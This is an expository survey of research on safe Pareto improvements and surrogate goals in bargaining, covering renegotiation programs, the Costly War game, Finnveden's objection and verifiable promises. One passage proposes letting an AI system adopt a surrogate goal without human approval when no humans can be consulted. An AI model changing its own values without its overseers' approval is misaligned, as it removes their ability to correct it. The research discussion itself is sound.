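Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia expect a series of similar disputes, and Aliceland offers only its own version. If Bobbesia refuses once, it gives up 3 if they clash. If the refusal persuades Aliceland to offer the even version from then on, Bobbesia gains 1 in every later clash. So refusing is worthwhile if Bobbesia expects more than three further disputes, or more than six if the refusal has a 50% chance of working. Aliceland can reason the same way about refusing the even version, which means giving up 4 at first but may gain it 1 in each later clash. As long as both hold out, they have no SPI and every clash is a war.

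A variant of the Wingman Dilemma shows why the other side might believe such a refusal. Suppose that one time in ten, the second friend would get 2 from a clash instead of 0, and only that friend knows when. A fair coin is worth 1.5, so the second friend would honestly turn it down only then. To make sure the friends always agree, a mediator would have to offer the second friend 2 and the first friend only 1. Kovařík saw this as a trade-off between a fair SPI and one that the parties are sure to accept. But the prospect of that offer also gives the second friend a reason to turn down the fair coin even when a clash is worth 0.

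Kovařík suggested that the parties could instead reveal their preferences privately to a trusted third party, which would choose an SPI that suited them both without announcing in advance which outcomes it would replace. That would keep the parties from learning too much about each other, but a party may also mislead the third party if it expects exaggeration to get it a better SPI. Kovařík thought such bluffing was inherent in repeated dealings between parties with private information, and did not expect to find a simple way around it.

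## Whether parties can avoid disaster without agreeing on one improvement

DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to avoid the selection problem by having each side list many acceptable substitutes for conflict instead of naming one. They proved that, under certain assumptions, both sides can lengthen their lists without making themselves worse off until the lists overlap. Each side then gets at least what it would have got by giving in completely. This prevents disasters but does not guarantee a good deal, and DiGiovanni has since accepted that the algorithm behind the proof needs reworking.

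### The Costly War game

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) explains the idea with a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a territory worth 100. They can divide it in any way they like. If they fail to agree, they fight a war, and each gets −50 on average. A country that gave up the whole territory would get 0.

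Each country has to commit to a bargaining program before it knows which one the other has chosen. If Aliceland thinks that Bobbesia will probably give in only to a demand for everything, its best choice is to demand everything and threaten war. If Bobbesia thinks the same about Aliceland, they go to war. An even split would avoid this, but a country that always adapted to the other's demand would let the other take whatever it liked.

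An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Here, the efficient outcomes are those that divide up the whole territory. The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) gives each country what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least:

mᵢ = the lowest payoff that country i gets in any efficient outcome.

Aliceland's least preferred division gives everything to Bobbesia, and Bobbesia's gives everything to Aliceland. The PMM is therefore (0, 0), where each country gets the same payoff as if it had surrendered completely, although neither wins the territory. They could reach this outcome by leaving the territory empty, which wastes 100 but is still 50 better for each of them than war.

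Macé and colleagues credit the economist Matthew Rabin with showing that players who know each other's strategies exactly get at least their PMM payoffs. Their own result covers countries whose beliefs about each other's programs may be wrong.

### One fallback each

A renegotiation program bargains as the country would have done anyway, but offers a fallback if the talks fail. The simplest version works as follows:

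1. Read the other country's program. If it is not a renegotiation program, bargain with it as before.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if both countries bargained as before.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs name the same better outcome as a fallback, carry out the fallback.
4. Otherwise, carry out the original outcome.

Suppose both countries demand 60. By default they go to war, but if both programs name an even split as the fallback, each country gets 50. If the original demands had been compatible, the fallback would have made no difference.

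DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a country expects to do at least as well with such a renegotiation program as with its original one. If the other country does not renegotiate, or names a different fallback, the outcome does not change. If it names the same fallback, both countries are better off. The proof assumes that the other country does not punish this willingness to renegotiate and bargains exactly as it would have with the original program.

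Each country can adopt a renegotiation program without signing a joint agreement, but the outcome changes only if both adopt one. The same is true of the program that cooperates only with copies of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

But the SPI selection problem remains, because the two fallbacks have to match. If Aliceland and Bobbesia each name a 60–40 division in their own favour, they go to war.

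### Lists of fallbacks

The countries are more likely to find a match if each country's program lists every fallback the country would accept. For example, Aliceland might accept any improvement on war that gives Bobbesia no more than 40, while Bobbesia accepts any that gives Aliceland no more than 30. The two lists overlap, although neither contains the other country's favourite outcome. The best outcome on both lists is 30 for Aliceland and 40 for Bobbesia, which the countries could reach by leaving the remaining 30 percent of the territory empty.

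When the lists share several efficient outcomes, the programs need a rule for choosing between them. Suppose each country would let the other have up to 60. Every division from 40–60 to 60–40 is then on both lists, and a rule that favours Aliceland would pick 60–40.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice of rule does not give the countries one more thing to fight over. If Bobbesia dislikes the rule, it can shorten its list so that Aliceland gets at most 50, and the same rule then picks an even split. The countries can reach the same outcomes under any rule by changing their lists, so they should care no more about which rule they use than about which programming language they use. This argument is plausible as long as each country expects the other to adjust its list to suit the rule. Aliceland would hold out for the rule that favoured it if it expected Bobbesia to keep the same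 list under any rule.

### Why each list has to depend on the other

Lists alone do not guarantee the PMM. Suppose Aliceland wants to make stubbornness expensive, so it accepts only fallbacks that leave Bobbesia with −20 or less. (Such a fallback could be a lottery that includes some chance of war.) Aliceland is wondering whether to add the PMM to its list. The answer depends on Bobbesia's list:

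| Fallbacks that Bobbesia accepts | Outcome without the PMM on Aliceland's list | Outcome with it |
|---|---|---|
| Those that give Aliceland −10 or less, and the PMM | −10, −20 | 0, 0 |
| Those that give Aliceland 30 or less | 30, −20 | Possibly 0, 0 |

Adding the PMM helps both countries against the first list, but Aliceland may lose 30 by adding it against the second. The shared list would then include both the PMM and the outcome worth 30 to Aliceland, and the rule might pick the PMM.

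DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program read the other's list before it chooses its own, which they call conditional set-valued renegotiation. Aliceland can then include the PMM when it faces the first list and leave it out when it faces the second.

### The additions that guarantee the PMM

The last step is to specify what each country should add. Let *u* be the outcome that the two programs would otherwise reach, including any renegotiation. Country *i* adds every outcome *v* that satisfies two conditions, where *j* is the other country:

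vᵢ ≥ max(mᵢ, uᵢ) and vⱼ = max(mⱼ, uⱼ).

Country *i* has to get at least its PMM payoff and at least as much as it would have got otherwise. The other country gets its PMM payoff, or what it would have got otherwise if that is more. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this set of outcomes the country's Pareto meet projection. In the Costly War game, it works like this:

| Outcome without additions | Aliceland adds | Bobbesia adds | Outcome that both add |
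|---|---|---|---|
| −50, −50 (war) | Bobbesia gets 0, Aliceland gets 0 to 100 | Aliceland gets 0, Bobbesia gets 0 to 100 | 0, 0 |
| −10, −20 | Bobbesia gets 0, Aliceland gets 0 to 100 | Aliceland gets 0, Bobbesia gets 0 to 100 | 0, 0 |
| 30, −20 | Bobbesia gets 0, Aliceland gets 30 to 100 | Aliceland gets 30, Bobbesia gets 0 to 70 | 30, 0 |
| 30, 40 | Bobbesia gets 40, Aliceland gets 30 to 60 | Aliceland gets 30, Bobbesia gets 40 to 70 | 30, 40 |

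In the first row, Aliceland adds every outcome from the PMM up to its favourite, in which it gets the whole territory. Bobbesia does the same for its own favourite. Each list reflects only that country's interests, but both contain the PMM, so the countries avoid war without agreeing on a fair division. In the third row, Bobbesia's payoff rises to 0 and Aliceland keeps its 30. In the last row, both countries already get more than their PMM payoffs, so the additions guarantee no further gain.

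### Why not offer more?

Although both countries would prefer an even split to an empty territory, Aliceland offers Bobbesia only 0 because a better fallback would give Bobbesia a reason to bargain harder.

Suppose Bobbesia believes that Aliceland would certainly accept an even split, and would give in to a demand for everything with probability *p*. If Aliceland refuses, Bobbesia gets *F*. Demanding everything is then better than demanding half if

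100*p* + (1 − *p*)*F* > 50.

| Bobbesia's payoff if the talks fail (*F*) | Value of *p* above which it should demand everything | Would it rather give up the territory than let the talks fail? |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (war) | 67% | Yes |
| 0 (PMM) | 50% | Indifferent |
| 25 | 33% | No |
| 50 | 0% | No |

The last column shows why Aliceland stops at 0. If it offered 25, Bobbesia would never give up the whole territory, because it could get 25 by refusing. Bobbesia would also remove from its list every fallback that gave it less than 25, including Aliceland's favourite. If Aliceland offers only 0, Bobbesia has nothing to gain from removing those fallbacks. The PMM is the most that Aliceland can offer without making failed talks better for Bobbesia than complete surrender.

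But the middle column shows that even the PMM makes hard bargaining safer than it is when failure means war. Suppose each country puts *p* at 60 percent. Both demand half and get 50 if failure means war, but both demand everything and get 0 if failure means the PMM. Renegotiation then leaves each country 50 worse off, because without it they would have split evenly and avoided war anyway. The theorem does not rule this out, because it holds fixed each country's beliefs about the other's program and addresses only whether a longer list would help.

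### The theorem and what it assumes

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a country expects to do at least as well with these additions to its program as without them, whatever the program is. If both countries make them, each gets at least its PMM payoff.

The proof compares how Aliceland does with and without the additions against every program Aliceland thinks Bobbesia might use. If Bobbesia's list contains none of the additions, the outcome stays the same. If it contains some, the shared list gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both countries as the one they would have reached. So the additions never make Aliceland worse off, and the same reasoning applies to Bobbesia. Once both countries have made their additions, their lists always share an outcome that gives each country at least its PMM payoff.

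The result rests on six assumptions:

- **Complete information.** Both countries know what each outcome is worth to each of them and which programs they could choose. Macé and colleagues expected that they could extend the result to private information by using commitments that disclose it conditionally.
- **Independent commitments.** Neither country tries to influence the other's choice of program or treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
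- **Verifiable programs.** Each country can read the other's program and knows that it is binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require less for their written agreements, since the countries only need to be able to check afterwards that both kept their promises.
- **A consistent rule for choosing among shared fallbacks.** If a country adds outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the rule would have picked, the new pick must also be at least as good for everyone. Otherwise, adding (30, 0) could make the rule jump from (30, −20) to a third outcome such as (10, 5), and Aliceland would regret the addition.
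- **Tie-breaking towards longer lists.** A country that expects to do equally well with two lists uses the longer one.
- **No punishment.** Each country is certain that the other will not respond to the additions by removing fallbacks from its own list. It is also certain that a country that does not renegotiate will treat it no differently for being willing to do so.

DiGiovanni reported in the 2026 agenda that, according to unpublished work, the core of the argument does not seem to depend on independent commitments. But this still needs checking, because a country that can broadcast its program first may change what the other chooses. In the earlier post, Macé and colleagues said that, under stronger assumptions about beliefs, they could handle countries that move in turn. Each country would then promise participation independence, meaning it would make the same demands even if the other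 were unwilling to renegotiate.

The result depends on the tie-breaking assumption. By the same proof, Aliceland also does no worse by adding only its favourite outcome, in which it gets everything. If Bobbesia also added only its own favourite, the lists would not overlap and the countries would go to war. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a country might as well add the rest, since doing so does it no harm. But a country with even a slight reason to keep its list short, such as a wish to look tough, would no longer be indifferent.

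### How little the bound promises

Under these assumptions, no stronger guarantee is possible. Suppose Aliceland thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Bobbesia's list includes Aliceland's favourite outcome. Offering Bobbesia at most 0 gives Aliceland 100 if the list includes that outcome and 0 otherwise, for an average of 60. Suppose also that offering Bobbesia up to 50 would guarantee Aliceland 50. Aliceland then does better on average by offering at most 0. If Bobbesia reasons the same way, neither offers more than 0 and both get nothing.

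More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues considered programs that renegotiate many times and must improve on the previous outcome in every round. If each country expects the other to raise its offers steeply and concede almost everything in the final round, its best response is to raise its own offers as slowly as possible. If both raise their offers by 0.1 in each of ten rounds, they improve on the PMM every time but finish with only 1 each, out of a territory worth 100. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that the final gain can be arbitrarily small, however many rounds there are.

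How much the PMM is worth depends on the dispute. In what DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Scheduling Game, two players get 3 and 1 if they settle on one player's favourite plan, 1 and 3 if they settle on the other's, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. The PMM there is 1 each, half of the most they could get between them. Applying the definition to some other disputes gives less encouraging results:

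| Dispute | Payoffs if bargaining fails | PMM | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly War game | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50 each |
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 each |
| Wingman Dilemma | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| Territory worth 10, with one side stronger | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| Demand Game | −3, −3 | −5, −5 | None |

In the Wingman Dilemma, the two friends already get their PMM payoffs when they clash, because being wingman to a cool guy is worth no more than a clash. In the dispute over a territory worth 10, the stronger side expects 4 from a war and would get 0 by surrendering, so guaranteeing PMM payoffs does not rule out war.

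The Demand Game is the most difficult case for the bound. Invading an unarmed country is an efficient outcome because the invader gets 5, more than in any other outcome. The victim gets −5, and either country could be the victim, so the PMM is −5 for each, which is worse than the war they want to avoid. The bound would help only if the countries could first rule out invasions. The PMM would then be (0, 0), which is 3 better for each country than war.

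The guarantee is therefore most useful when conflict is so bad that both sides would rather accept any demand. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where the result ensures that two such sides avoid annihilation. In the Costly War game, the PMM would still be (0, 0) if each country's payoff from war were −5,000 instead of −50, so the guaranteed gain would be a hundred times as large. But if at least one side would rather fight than surrender completely, the two may still go to war.

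### Finnveden's objection

The no-punishment assumption originally seemed mild, but the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the argument for it overlooks how Aliceland's additions change Bobbesia's risks. The argument was that the additions offer Bobbesia nothing better than Bobbesia's PMM payoff or what it would have got anyway, so Bobbesia seemed to have no reason to respond by shortening its own list. *Update for readers*, a co-author's comment under Macé and colleagues' online post, calls this argument "pretty questionable" because of Finnveden's point.

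The problem is that the algorithm offers the fallback to any country that uses this kind of renegotiation program, however aggressive its list. Suppose the talks have failed and Bobbesia can choose between two lists. With a flexible list, Aliceland would get 70 and Bobbesia 30. With a stubborn list, Bobbesia would accept less than 60 only if the only alternative were war. Bobbesia thinks Aliceland's program will give way to the stubborn list with probability *q*.

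| | If Aliceland's program offers no fallback | If it always offers the PMM |
|---|---|---|
| Bobbesia's payoff if Aliceland does not give way | −50 | 0 |
| Value of *q* above which the stubborn list is better | 73% | 50% |
| Bobbesia's average from the stubborn list if *q* is 60% | 16 | 36 |
| Bobbesia's payoff from the flexible list | 30 | 30 |

If *q* is 60 percent, Bobbesia should be stubborn if Aliceland's program includes the fallback and flexible if it doesn't. Bobbesia can read the program, so it can use a different list in each case. Adding the fallback therefore reduces Aliceland's payoff from 70 to 40 if its program gives way, or to 0 if it does not.

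This doesn't change the theorem's logic, since a country that is certain of avoiding punishment still has no reason to leave out the additions. But the assumption no longer looks mild, because a sensible opponent may well respond by bargaining harder.

The proposed repair is for Aliceland to add the fallback only if Bobbesia does not bargain harder because of it. In the example, the stubborn list would again risk war, so Bobbesia would do better to stay flexible. DiGiovanni argues that this condition makes the no-punishment assumption plausible again, since Bobbesia would lose the fallback by exploiting it.

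To apply the condition, Aliceland's program has to work out how Bobbesia's program would have responded without the fallback. The condition may also miss some aggression. Suppose Bobbesia expects most countries to offer the fallback and decides to be stubborn towards all of them, whether they offer it or not. Bobbesia's list is then the same with and without Aliceland's fallback, so comparing the two would not reveal the aggression.

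The repair does not yet have a proof. *Update for readers* describes it as promising but uncertain and mentions plans for an updated paper. In April 2026, DiGiovanni wrote that the repair appeared straightforward but still needed formal confirmation, and listed a reworked algorithm among the agenda's research goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's page for the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues links to the original preprint and the conference version and mentions no correction.

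### When parties judge each other by simple facts

A conditional offer also does not address countries that refuse to renegotiate at all. DiGiovanni credits Finnveden and James Faville with the objection that such countries may treat SPI users as a group more harshly.

The theorem assumes that other countries have no reason to bargain harder against Aliceland's new program than against its old one. The two programs behave identically towards a country that does not renegotiate, so anyone who studied the new one closely would see that bargaining harder against it brings no extra benefit. But Bobbesia may avoid studying it closely, because if Bobbesia adjusts its demands to exactly how stubborn Aliceland's program is, Aliceland has a reason to write a more stubborn one. Bobbesia may instead look only at coarse facts, such as whether Aliceland uses safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) at all. It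 may then guess that countries that use SPIs are more anxious to avoid war, and demand more from all of them.

Suppose Bobbesia demands 50 from most countries but 70 from any that use a renegotiation program, and does not use one itself. Aliceland demands 50. With its old program, Aliceland would get half the territory. If it adopts a renegotiation program, it gets a war and ends up 100 worse off than with the old program. No fallback applies because Bobbesia does not renegotiate.

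Whether Aliceland should still adopt it depends on how many such countries it expects to meet. Suppose that everyone else renegotiates, and that talks with them fail one time in five. The fallback then saves Aliceland 50 in each of those failures, or 10 per dispute on average. If a fraction *r* of the countries it meets behave like Bobbesia, the program is worthwhile only if

10(1 − *r*) > 100*r*,

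which means that *r* has to be below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If talks with the others failed half the time, the limit would be 20 percent. DiGiovanni's agenda lists as an open question how well the theorem survives when parties set their demands in this way.

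## Whether unchanged demands can be guaranteed and checked

A party may refuse an SPI that would benefit everyone because it fears that the other side will demand more. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this fear. Bobbesia may fear that Aliceland will join the SPI and bargain harder because failed talks are no longer a disaster, or that Aliceland will stay out and bargain harder because Bobbesia is willing to join.

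Bobbesia can address the first fear by joining only if that won't raise Aliceland's demands. But it cannot impose conditions on a country that stays out, so its only protection against the second fear is the no-punishment assumption, which may fail if countries judge each other by simple facts.

### Two meanings of "the same demands"

DiGiovanni's agenda offers two working definitions of unchanged demands:

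- **Participation independence:** a party's demands are the same as if the other side had not joined the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a party's demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join.

An agent can satisfy the first condition but violate the second. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the other side would stay out.

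The Costly War game shows how this could happen. The territory is worth 100, and war is worth -50 to each country. Suppose the SPI replaces war with a fallback worth 20 to each. Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia would accept a demand for 50, and thinks there is an 85 percent chance that it would accept a demand for 60. If rejection leads to the fallback, demanding 60 is worth 54 on average, so Aliceland demands 60. If rejection leads to war, demanding 60 is worth only 43.5 on average, so Aliceland demands 50. Aliceland has to choose its demand before it knows whether Bobbesia will join the SPI. It expects Bobbesia to join, so it demands 60 even if Bobbesia turns out not to.

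If Bobbesia in fact insists on 50, its payoffs depend on Aliceland's policy as follows:

| Aliceland's demand | Bobbesia joins | Bobbesia stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 if Bobbesia joins, 50 if it stays out | 20 | 50 |
| 60 in either case | 20 | −50 |
| 50 in either case | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row violates participation independence, and Bobbesia responds by staying out. In the second row, which is the agenda's example, Bobbesia should join because 20 is better than a war, but it would have got 50 if Aliceland had never expected an SPI. Only the policy in the last row satisfies both conditions.

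To write the conditions formally, let pᵢ be the program to which party i applies the SPI. Let pᵢᴾ be the program it would have chosen if the others had used their original programs, and pᵢꟳ the one it would have chosen if it had believed that they would. Participation independence requires demand preservation and

pᵢ = pᵢᴾ for every party i,

while foreknowledge independence requires demand preservation and

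pᵢ = pᵢꟳ for every party i.

### Does the second condition matter?

If participation independence holds, Aliceland's demands don't depend on whether Bobbesia joins, so joining cannot weaken Bobbesia's bargaining position. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, renegotiation programs satisfy this condition because the parties choose their programs independently and each program makes its original demand whether or not the other side renegotiates. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, participation independence is enough to make both sides prefer the SPI.

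DiGiovanni finds the exact argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it protects parties who never use SPIs. Suppose a developer builds an SPI into its AI system, but other systems refuse to take part. If the developer's system still makes the demands it would have made without the SPI, the developer has at least not made conflict with those other systems more likely. In the second row of the table, by contrast, Aliceland's hope for an SPI leads to war with a country that would have settled for half.

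Foreknowledge independence also matters to a party that can refuse an SPI as a matter of policy. If Aliceland's demand is fixed at 60, Bobbesia loses 70 by refusing the SPI, but refusing may still benefit it over a series of disputes if it persuades Aliceland to return to demanding 50. So participation independence is enough to make joining attractive once the demands are fixed, but it doesn't stop the prospect of an SPI from raising them.

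The second condition is probably harder to satisfy. It covers everything that shapes an agent's demands, including how its developers train it and what they expect other systems to do. DiGiovanni lists two open questions: whether the condition is necessary, and which bargaining decisions a developer would have to leave to a successor with a surrogate goal.

### Goals before demands

Whether a surrogate goal keeps demands unchanged may depend on when the agent adopts it. Suppose Aliceland's AI system faces the same choice between demanding 50 and demanding 60, but Bobbesia will carry out a threat if the demand fails. Aliceland would lose 50 if the original threat were carried out. The surrogate threat would not harm Aliceland's original goals, but a system with the surrogate goal treats it as an equal loss.

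If the system adopts the goal first, it cares about the threats that its demands provoke. Demanding 60 is worth 43.5 to it on average, the same as when failure meant war, so it demands 50. It would make the same choice if it knew that Bobbesia would ignore the surrogate goal, because it minds the surrogate threat as much as the original one. A surrogate goal might therefore provide foreknowledge independence without anyone having to work out what the system would have done in a world without SPIs.

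Now suppose the system sets its demand first, knowing that it will adopt the surrogate goal later. By its current values, it will lose only the territory if the demand fails. Demanding 60 is worth 51 on average, so it commits to 60 and then adopts the surrogate goal to avoid the risk. Bobbesia faces a higher demand, which also makes real harm more likely if Bobbesia ignores the surrogate goal.

An agent that set its demand before it had heard of surrogate goals had no such reason to inflate it. But other parties may find it hard to distinguish this agent from one that already knew of them, since both set their demands before adopting the surrogate goal. An agent that adopts the goal before making any bargaining commitments avoids the suspicion that it inflated its demand.

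The order also has to cover the developer's decisions. A developer that trains an unusually stubborn system because it plans to add a surrogate goal afterwards has in effect set the demands first.

### Commitments that leave no room for an SPI

Agents may also make early commitments that prevent them from using an SPI. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit to the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

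Each system may keep its demand unconditional even though both can make conditional commitments. If one promised to lower its demand on finding that the other had made an incompatible commitment, the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is still possible when a system's demand is fixed. A renegotiation program, for example, keeps its original demand and changes only what happens when talks fail. But if a system also binds its successor to fight whenever the other side refuses the demand, the successor cannot accept a less destructive substitute for fighting.

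Developers could cause the same problem with a rule unrelated to bargaining. In the agenda's example, they forbid their AI system from changing its values without human approval, to keep it from developing unintended goals. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of unintended goals.

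Waiting too long can also be dangerous. Conflict may break out before the parties have agreed to an SPI, or the other side may commit first and have less reason to join. DiGiovanni also warns that discouraging hasty commitments might delay the commitments that SPIs need. An agent that wants to use a surrogate goal should therefore adopt it early but leave its demands open for longer, so a general rule against early commitments would be too broad.

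DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs without special help, but thinks that early systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether current models behave or reason in ways that would rule out SPIs.

### Better than the default, but better than everything else?

Caspar Oesterheld's post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, which DiGiovanni's agenda summarises, raises a problem separate from whether parties would keep their original demands. Even if an SPI is certain to be better than the default, that doesn't explain why a party should choose it over every other instruction it could give.

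Oesterheld and Conitzer guarantee only that the new game Γˢ is at least as good as the original game Γ. If the parties could instead give their representatives some third game Γ\*, nothing guarantees that Γˢ is at least as good as Γ\*.

The Demand Game illustrates the gap. Instead of using the harmless copy, Aliceland could order its commission to make an armed demand whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission acts as it would have by default, Aliceland's payoffs are:

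| What the commissions would have done by default | Default | Harmless copy | Order to demand, armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Both refrain | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The harmless copy is never worse than the default. The armed order is better than the copy if both commissions would have refrained, but worse if Bobbesia's would have demanded. If Aliceland's commission would have demanded with probability 1/4, the order is better on average when the probability that Bobbesia's would have demanded is below 3/16. So to choose between the two, Aliceland has to estimate how likely Bobbesia's commission was to demand, and SPIs were supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

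Oesterheld's proposed answer is to split the choice into parts, which he calls decision factorization. Aliceland first decides whether to adopt the SPI, and only then decides what other commitments to make. It can then ask whether the SPI helps with each commission it might appoint, so it no longer has to compare the SPI with the armed order. The SPI helps with the usual commission and even more with hardliners who always demand, so Aliceland should adopt it whichever commission it later prefers.

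This only works if Aliceland can combine the SPI with each of its other options. It also gives Bobbesia no assurance, because Aliceland will prefer hardliners once it has the SPI, which leaves Bobbesia worse off than it would be without the SPI. But suppose Aliceland's parliament itself comes to dislike a harmless clash as much as a war, so that it too scores the clash at −3. Both commissions are then worth 0.75 to it, and it has no reason to switch to hardliners. So splitting the decision is much more convincing for a surrogate goal that changes what the decision-maker wants than for an instruction that changes only what its representatives want. Oesterheld, cited in the agenda, says that agents should adopt surrogate goals before deciding on other commitments.

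DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap differently, by looking for an SPI that improves on any set of original programs. An order to make an armed demand is then another original program, and Aliceland can turn it into a renegotiation program that makes the same demand but offers a fallback. No default has a special status, so the SPI doesn't have to compete with instructions outside the comparison. But Aliceland still needs a reason to prefer the new version before it knows what Bobbesia will do, and DiGiovanni and colleagues rely on their assumptions about beliefs to provide one.

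### Reading a program and inspecting a goal

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, each party can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to a different program. Aliceland could run Bobbesia's code against a program that renegotiates and one that does not, and see whether Bobbesia's demand is the same in both cases.

The code would not show what Bobbesia would have written if it had expected no SPI. A program that demands 60 from everybody looks the same whether its author always wanted 60 or raised the demand from 50 because failure had become less harmful. Reading programs can therefore help establish participation independence, at least when the parties choose them independently, but foreknowledge independence also depends on what the parties believed when they chose.

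As an alternative, DiGiovanni hopes to explore leaving all the bargaining to an AI system with a surrogate goal and letting other parties inspect that goal. Inspection could show that the system treats original and surrogate threats equally. But other parties would also need to know that the developer cannot overrule the system during the talks and did not make it more stubborn in advance, so they would need some evidence about its training as well.

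Sauerberg and Oesterheld think it is generally hard to prove that a representative is acting on substitute values. Others need a detailed view of how it makes decisions, which may be possible for some software but seems infeasible when the decisions are made by people with a stake in the outcome. For instance, a parliament could publish its commissioners' pay scale, but it could not easily prove that they had no other reason to please their country.

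### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises that outsiders can check by watching the players' actions. If a player breaks its promise, a court can punish it or its reputation can suffer. The players can make all decisions themselves and keep their own values.

The simplest such promise is to never take a certain action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this disarmament. In their example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each can make a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a contract lawyer, so she can also hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can protect himself by insisting on a simple contract, but this gives both of them less flexibility.

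By default, Alice includes loopholes because she gains from them whatever else happens. Bob expects this and insists on a simple contract. If Alice instead promises not to use loopholes, Bob can agree to a more complicated contract. Each cell shows how the payoffs change, with Alice's first:

| Alice's demand ↓ / Bob's demand → | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
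| **Medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **High** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Every payoff rises by exactly 1. For example, if Alice demands a lot instead of a medium amount, she still gains 2 when Bob makes a low demand and loses 3 when he makes a medium one. Neither of them has a new reason to bargain harder, even if they knew about the promise long before the talks, and neither has to prove what they would have demanded without the promise.

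Anyone who reads the finished contract can look for loopholes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine that Alice makes her promise in front of friends she shares with Bob, so that breaking it would disgrace her. Once Bob has accepted a complicated contract, she could raise her payoff by up to 3 by adding loopholes. The disgrace must therefore lower her payoff by more than 3 if the friends are sure to notice, or by more than 6 if they have only an even chance of noticing.

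Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that Bob has no reason to insist on a simple contract once the loopholes are gone. But in their payoffs, he then gets exactly the same from either kind of contract. The improvement therefore depends on Bob either choosing the complicated contract when he is indifferent or gaining at least slightly from its flexibility. If he still insisted on a simple contract, Alice's payoff would be 1 lower than by default.

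The promise can also lead to talks that would not otherwise happen, because it makes negotiating worth 1 more to each side and leaves the value of walking away unchanged. This is harmless between two willing partners, but a similar promise that made extortion more rewarding could attract new threateners, even if it gave existing ones no reason to demand more.

### When such promises are available

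The even agreement over the seaway is a second kind of promise that others can check. Under it, the gains and losses from sending a navy shrink by the same proportion, so, as with the contract, neither country has a new reason to be aggressive.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved when two players can find an agreement that rescales their payoffs like this. They allow lotteries over any of the real outcomes. If the default can lead to at least two different payoff combinations, the answer depends on how many of those combinations are efficient:

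- **None.** An SPI always exists.
- **One.** An SPI exists if each player's payoff there is the highest or lowest that player can get by default. If this is true of only one player, it depends on the game. If it is true of neither, no SPI exists.
- **Two or more.** No SPI exists.

The middle case arises because an SPI has to leave an efficient outcome unchanged. Suppose a player gets 3 in that outcome but could get 0 or 5 in others. Any rescaling that keeps 3 fixed and raises 0 has to lower 5, so the player would be worse off whenever they would otherwise have got 5. If 3 were the player's highest default payoff, the agreement could raise all the lower ones towards it.

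A computer can decide fairly quickly whether an agreement with lotteries exists, even for many players. Without lotteries, each written outcome has to stand for a single real one. The problem is still manageable for a fixed number of players, but the time needed grows faster as more players join.

Promises like Alice's are harder to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that deciding whether any set of forbidden actions would produce an SPI is NP-complete, even when only one of two players gives anything up. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly. Checking a particular proposal is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, which computer scientists believe is somewhat easier. These results concern the hardest cases, so Alice and Bob could still find a promise in a small game. But the results suggest that parties to a complicated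 dispute may fail to find an SPI even if one exists.

### When the promise refers to the default

A third kind of promise depends directly on what a player would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate it with the game that Oesterheld and Conitzer used for the two robots, where Robot 1 steals by default and Robot 2 guards the shared resource. Instead of giving Robot 1 substitute values, its owner promises that it will work honestly on whichever project it would have chosen as a thief. Robot 2 can then leave access open. The owners' payoffs are:

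| Projects chosen by Robot 1 and Robot 2 | Default: theft and guarding | With the promise: honest work and open access |
|---|---|---|
| First, first | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First, second | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Second, first | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Second, second | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both owners are better off in every row. The second owner's payoffs all rise by 1, so that owner has no reason to choose differently. But the first owner's incentives change. By default, if Robot 2 chooses the second project, the first owner loses 1 by insisting on the first. With the promise, the first owner gets 3 either way and can insist without losing anything.

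The first owner is therefore tempted to claim that Robot 1 would have chosen the first project all along. If the second owner believes this and gives way, the first owner gets 5 instead of 3. To guard against a false claim, the second owner needs credible evidence of what Robot 1 would have done, and watching it work honestly on the first project does not provide that evidence.

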